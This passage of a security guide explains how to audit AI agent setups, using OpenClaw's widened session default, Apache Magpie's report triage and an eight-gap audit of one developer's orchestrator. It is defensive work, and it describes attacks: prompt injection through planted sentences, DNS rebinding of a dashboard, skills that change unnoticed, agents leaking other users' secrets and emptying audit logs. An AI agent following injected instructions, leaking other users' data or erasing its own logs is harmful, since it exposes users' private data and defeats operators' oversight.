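Then in September, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), version 2026.9.2 widened the default from "agent", which covers conversations with the same agent, to "all" for installations that had never set the option. The release also turned on messaging between agents by default. On those installations, agents with session tools could now search other users' transcripts.

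The four questions give a different class for each of these installations:

| Installation | Class |
|---|---|
| One person runs several agents, all under one account and without sandboxes | Optional hardening, since the agents could already read the session files |
| A team has read the documentation and agreed that everyone may see everything | Accepted risk |
| A team left the option unset, relied on the narrower default and upgraded without reading the notes | Undeclared assumption |
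| An operator chose a narrow setting and a tool ignored it | Boundary flaw |

Pirch and colleagues did not make this distinction. In their test, one user told the agent a secret and another user asked for it. They counted the attack as successful if the agent revealed the secret. All four agents did, and OpenClaw did so with all four language models. The tests predate the wider default, but even the narrower "agent" setting can include other users' conversations with the same agent.

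### The maintainers' case and the researchers' case

The maintainers' case starts from the documentation. OpenClaw's creator writes in a post on its blog that it is built for "one trusted person per agent", so they argue that someone who puts strangers on one gateway has ignored both the published condition and the published remedy.

Reports that ignore the model also take time from real repairs. By 30 April 2026 the project had received 1,309 advisories since 10 January and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Each report takes a maintainer two to eight unbudgeted hours, according to a figure quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). At two hours each, the invalid reports alone would have taken about 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated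 that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate, and shut down its bug bounty programme.

These figures show how heavy the load is, but they can't show that the trust model is right, because OpenClaw's maintainers used that model to decide which reports were invalid. A report that questioned the model itself would count as invalid too.

The blog post also criticizes *Agents of Chaos*, the study of OpenClaw agents on shared Discord servers, because the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents administrator rights and used no sandbox. The criticism is fair, since readers took the paper as a description of the ordinary product. It applies much less to Pirch and colleagues, who mostly tested recommended defaults.

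They argue that software should be reasonably safe by default. They also found failures that would be unacceptable under any trust model. For example, OpenClaw's audit feature looks for "eval", a command that runs text as code, but it recognised only calls with both parentheses on the same line.

Maintainers and researchers can both be right about a shared gateway, because maintainers decide whether to publish a fix and an auditor decides whether an operator is safe. They still disagree about defaults, where the researchers have the better argument. A solo user inconvenienced by a narrow default notices immediately and can change one setting, while a team with a wide default may not notice the problem until someone reads a private conversation. OpenClaw put a warning near the top of the September release notes, and its audit command identifies agents with unrestricted access, but neither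 helps a team that updates automatically and runs no audit.

### How Apache Magpie routes a report

Apache Magpie, the set of agent skills for open-source maintainers, has a more formal procedure. Its threat model contains 36 properties that the project claims and 17 that it disclaims. A person handling a report works through nine steps and stops at the first that fits:

| Step | If the report... | Result |
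|---|---|---|
| 1 | matches a recorded non-finding | Close |
| 2 | concerns an unsupported component | Out of model |
| 3 | needs an unsupported configuration | Out of model |
| 4 | comes from a dependency that failed although Magpie used it as documented | Out of model |
| 5 | requires control of a trusted input | Out of model |
| 6 | requires an attacker whom the model excludes | Out of model |
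| 7 | concerns a property that Magpie disclaims | By design |
| 8 | violates a property that Magpie claims | Valid, or valid as hardening for an easily prevented misuse |
| 9 | fits none of the above | Model gap, which goes to the maintainers |

The threat model includes a worked example. Someone reports that Magpie's GitLab connection follows a redirect to another website and sends the login token there. The component is supported, and the threat model covers network attackers. No disclaimer applies, and Magpie's claimed security properties include never forwarding credentials from this connection to another site. The report reaches step 8 as valid, with critical severity.

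A "model gap" is close to an undeclared assumption. Magpie doesn't close model-gap reports by default. Each one triggers a revision of the threat model, which should then cover similar reports.

Because disclaimers come before claims, a disclaimer that is too broad will close a report about a real flaw before anyone checks what the project promised. Magpie's maintainers found this when they ran about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts through a draft. Three statements in the draft would have closed reports of problems that the project had already fixed. One was a disclaimer that rules forbidding certain shell commands are only advisory, but its wording also covered rules on the file-editing tools, which do work as a control. The maintainers narrowed all three, and a later review narrowed two more.

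The four audit questions cover broken promises before exclusions. This order avoids this problem but takes longer for each report, so it suits an auditor with eight gaps better than a project with hundreds of reports. Magpie compensates by letting only documented or maintainer-confirmed claims close a report, while a claim inferred from the code can only send it to a person. Testing against past problems is a good check on the wording, but it can't show how the model will handle a kind of report the project has never received.

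### Eight gaps in the developer's orchestrator

The auditor has run the earlier checks on a test copy of the developer's installation. The developer has confirmed the auditor's draft declaration, in which only the developer gives orders and the five agents act with the developer's rights. The orchestrator's README also includes a promise that agents can't alter the audit log.

Severity depends on the likely damage and what an attacker needs first. "Critical" means a stranger could run commands without first manipulating an agent. "High" means an attacker could do serious damage after a planted sentence or a bad skill has taken effect.

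| Gap | Evidence | Class | Severity | Cheapest fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard accepts orders without a login | A request with an invented host name added a task, and an agent ran it | Boundary flaw | Critical | Check the Host and Origin headers and require a long random password |
| GitHub token can write to every repository | GitHub's settings page lists 40 repositories and no expiry date, but last month's tasks used one | Undeclared assumption | High | Issue a token for the invoice repository with an expiry date and revoke the old one |
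| Skills update themselves | After a restart, an agent loaded a changed skill without notice | Undeclared assumption | High | Turn off automatic updates and record a hash of each reviewed skill |
| Agents share the developer's account | A command under that account changed the orchestrator's settings | Undeclared assumption | High | Run the agents' commands under a second account |
| Agents can rewrite the log | A command under the agents' account emptied the file | Boundary flaw | Medium | Make the file append-only and send a copy elsewhere |
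| Every command receives the model provider's key | A test script printed a fake key, which then appeared in a saved session | Undeclared assumption | Medium | Remove the key from the commands' environment and set a spending limit |
| Commands run without approval | A harmless command ran with no prompt, and the developer had turned prompts off | Accepted risk | Medium | Ask only before actions that are hard to undo |
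| Nobody signs the task file | One agent added a line and another carried it out | Optional hardening | Low | None until the agents have a separate account |

The dashboard is a boundary flaw because the declaration allows only the developer to give orders, but a web page could also give them through DNS rebinding. If the README had contained no guarantee about the log, the log would have been an undeclared assumption. If the README had only described the wrong date format for log entries, that would have been an ordinary mistake, and the auditor would have left it out of the findings.

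The token's class is less obvious. The declaration gives the agents the developer's rights on GitHub, so the token breaks no written limit at question 2. But at question 3, a stranger who plants a sentence that the agents follow gains write access to 40 repositories. The token is safe only if the agents never follow such a sentence, and at question 4, nobody has stated or accepted that condition. The shared account gets the same class for the same reason. The skills depend on a different condition, that the agents keep using the version of each skill that the developer read once. The developer assumed they would.

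The developer left a note in the settings explaining the missing prompts. They had appeared so often that the developer approved them without reading, and limiting what the commands can reach seemed more useful. This choice is reasonable, but it depends on fixing the token and the shared account, so the auditor records both fixes as conditions.

Signing the task file would add no security when everything runs under one account, but the auditor keeps the row, mainly so that the next reviewer doesn't recommend signatures.

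### The order of the fixes

The developer should first stop the orchestrator, which takes seconds and temporarily closes the critical gap. They should then replace the GitHub token, which takes a few minutes and limits the damage from most of the other gaps. This limit lasts because GitHub enforces it.

The developer then repairs the dashboard before restarting the orchestrator. The same afternoon, the developer can also turn off skill updates, protect the log and remove the model key from the commands' environment. The developer can protect the log before changing the account because, as long as becoming administrator requires a password, agents in the developer's account can't remove the log's append-only mark.

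The second account has high severity but comes later, because it takes the most work and may break build tools that expect the developer's home folder. Until it exists, a hijacked agent can undo the dashboard and skill-update repairs by editing the dashboard's code or turning updates back on. Once it exists, the developer should store the dashboard's password where the agents' account can't read it. Making the task file writable only by the dashboard's account then fixes the problem in the last row without signatures.

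If the developer can't do this work for a month, the gap can become an accepted risk only if the acceptance is written down. The entry should name the behaviour, give the reason and state when the acceptance ends. For example: "Agents run under my account until the end of January. Their token covers one repository, and this machine holds no client data. The acceptance ends early if anyone else can give the agents instructions."

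### After three colleagues join

Suppose three colleagues had started using the dashboard before the developer fixed anything. They all trust each other, but one is a designer who has no write access to the payments repository. The software is the same as before, yet four of the eight verdicts change:

| Gap | One developer | Four people | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Undeclared assumption, high | Boundary flaw, high | GitHub's permissions exclude the designer from payments, but an agent will push there on request |
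| Shared account | Undeclared assumption, high | Undeclared assumption, critical | A colleague can get the developer's private files by asking, with no planted sentence |
| No approval prompts | Accepted risk, medium | Undeclared assumption, high | The developer accepted this alone, and colleagues can now start commands that the developer never sees |
| Unsigned task file | Optional hardening, low | Undeclared assumption, medium | No line records which person ordered a task |

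The task file still doesn't need signatures. The dashboard can require each person to sign in, then record their name beside the task. This is enough as long as only the dashboard's account can change the file.

The dashboard remains a critical boundary flaw, but the simplest fix, one shared password, is no longer adequate. With four people using the same password, the team can't tell who logged in, and when one person leaves, the others need a new password. The verdicts on the skills, the log and the model key don't change, although the team now has to decide who reviews a new skill.

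Earlier fixes would have made the change easier. If the token had been limited to the invoice repository, the designer would have gained write access only there, and the four could have accepted that access with a one-sentence note. A second account would have kept the developer's private files out of reach from the start. The acceptance note for the shared account would have expired under its own terms on the day the first colleague joined.

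### What a basic audit cannot establish

A short list of findings doesn't show that few flaws remain. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw with AI tools and human reviewers after months of public hardening. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, 2 of them high and 16 medium. Some arose because permissions did not carry through a multi-step request, and others because a long-running task kept its access after someone had revoked it. An auditor with two days and a list of separate checks would probably miss most such flaws.

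The findings also apply only to the version and settings the auditor tested. OpenClaw had more than 80,000 commits by 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), or roughly 290 a day since it began. Version 2026.9.2 included 1,245 pull requests and widened access for anyone who had not changed one setting. An August audit that described that setting correctly would have been wrong after the update. The report should therefore name the exact version and list the settings each accepted risk depends on.

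An auditor also cannot test whether people deserve the trust the declaration gives them. The auditor can ask four colleagues whether they trust each other and record the answer, but the settings contain no evidence about whether they should.

Finally, the audit can't show that nobody has already exploited the gaps. If the agents could empty the log last month, a clean log from that month proves little. GitHub keeps its own activity record, which can reveal an unexpected push but not an agent reading a private file on the workstation. The developer should therefore replace every credential that the agents could read, even if the auditor found no sign of an attack.
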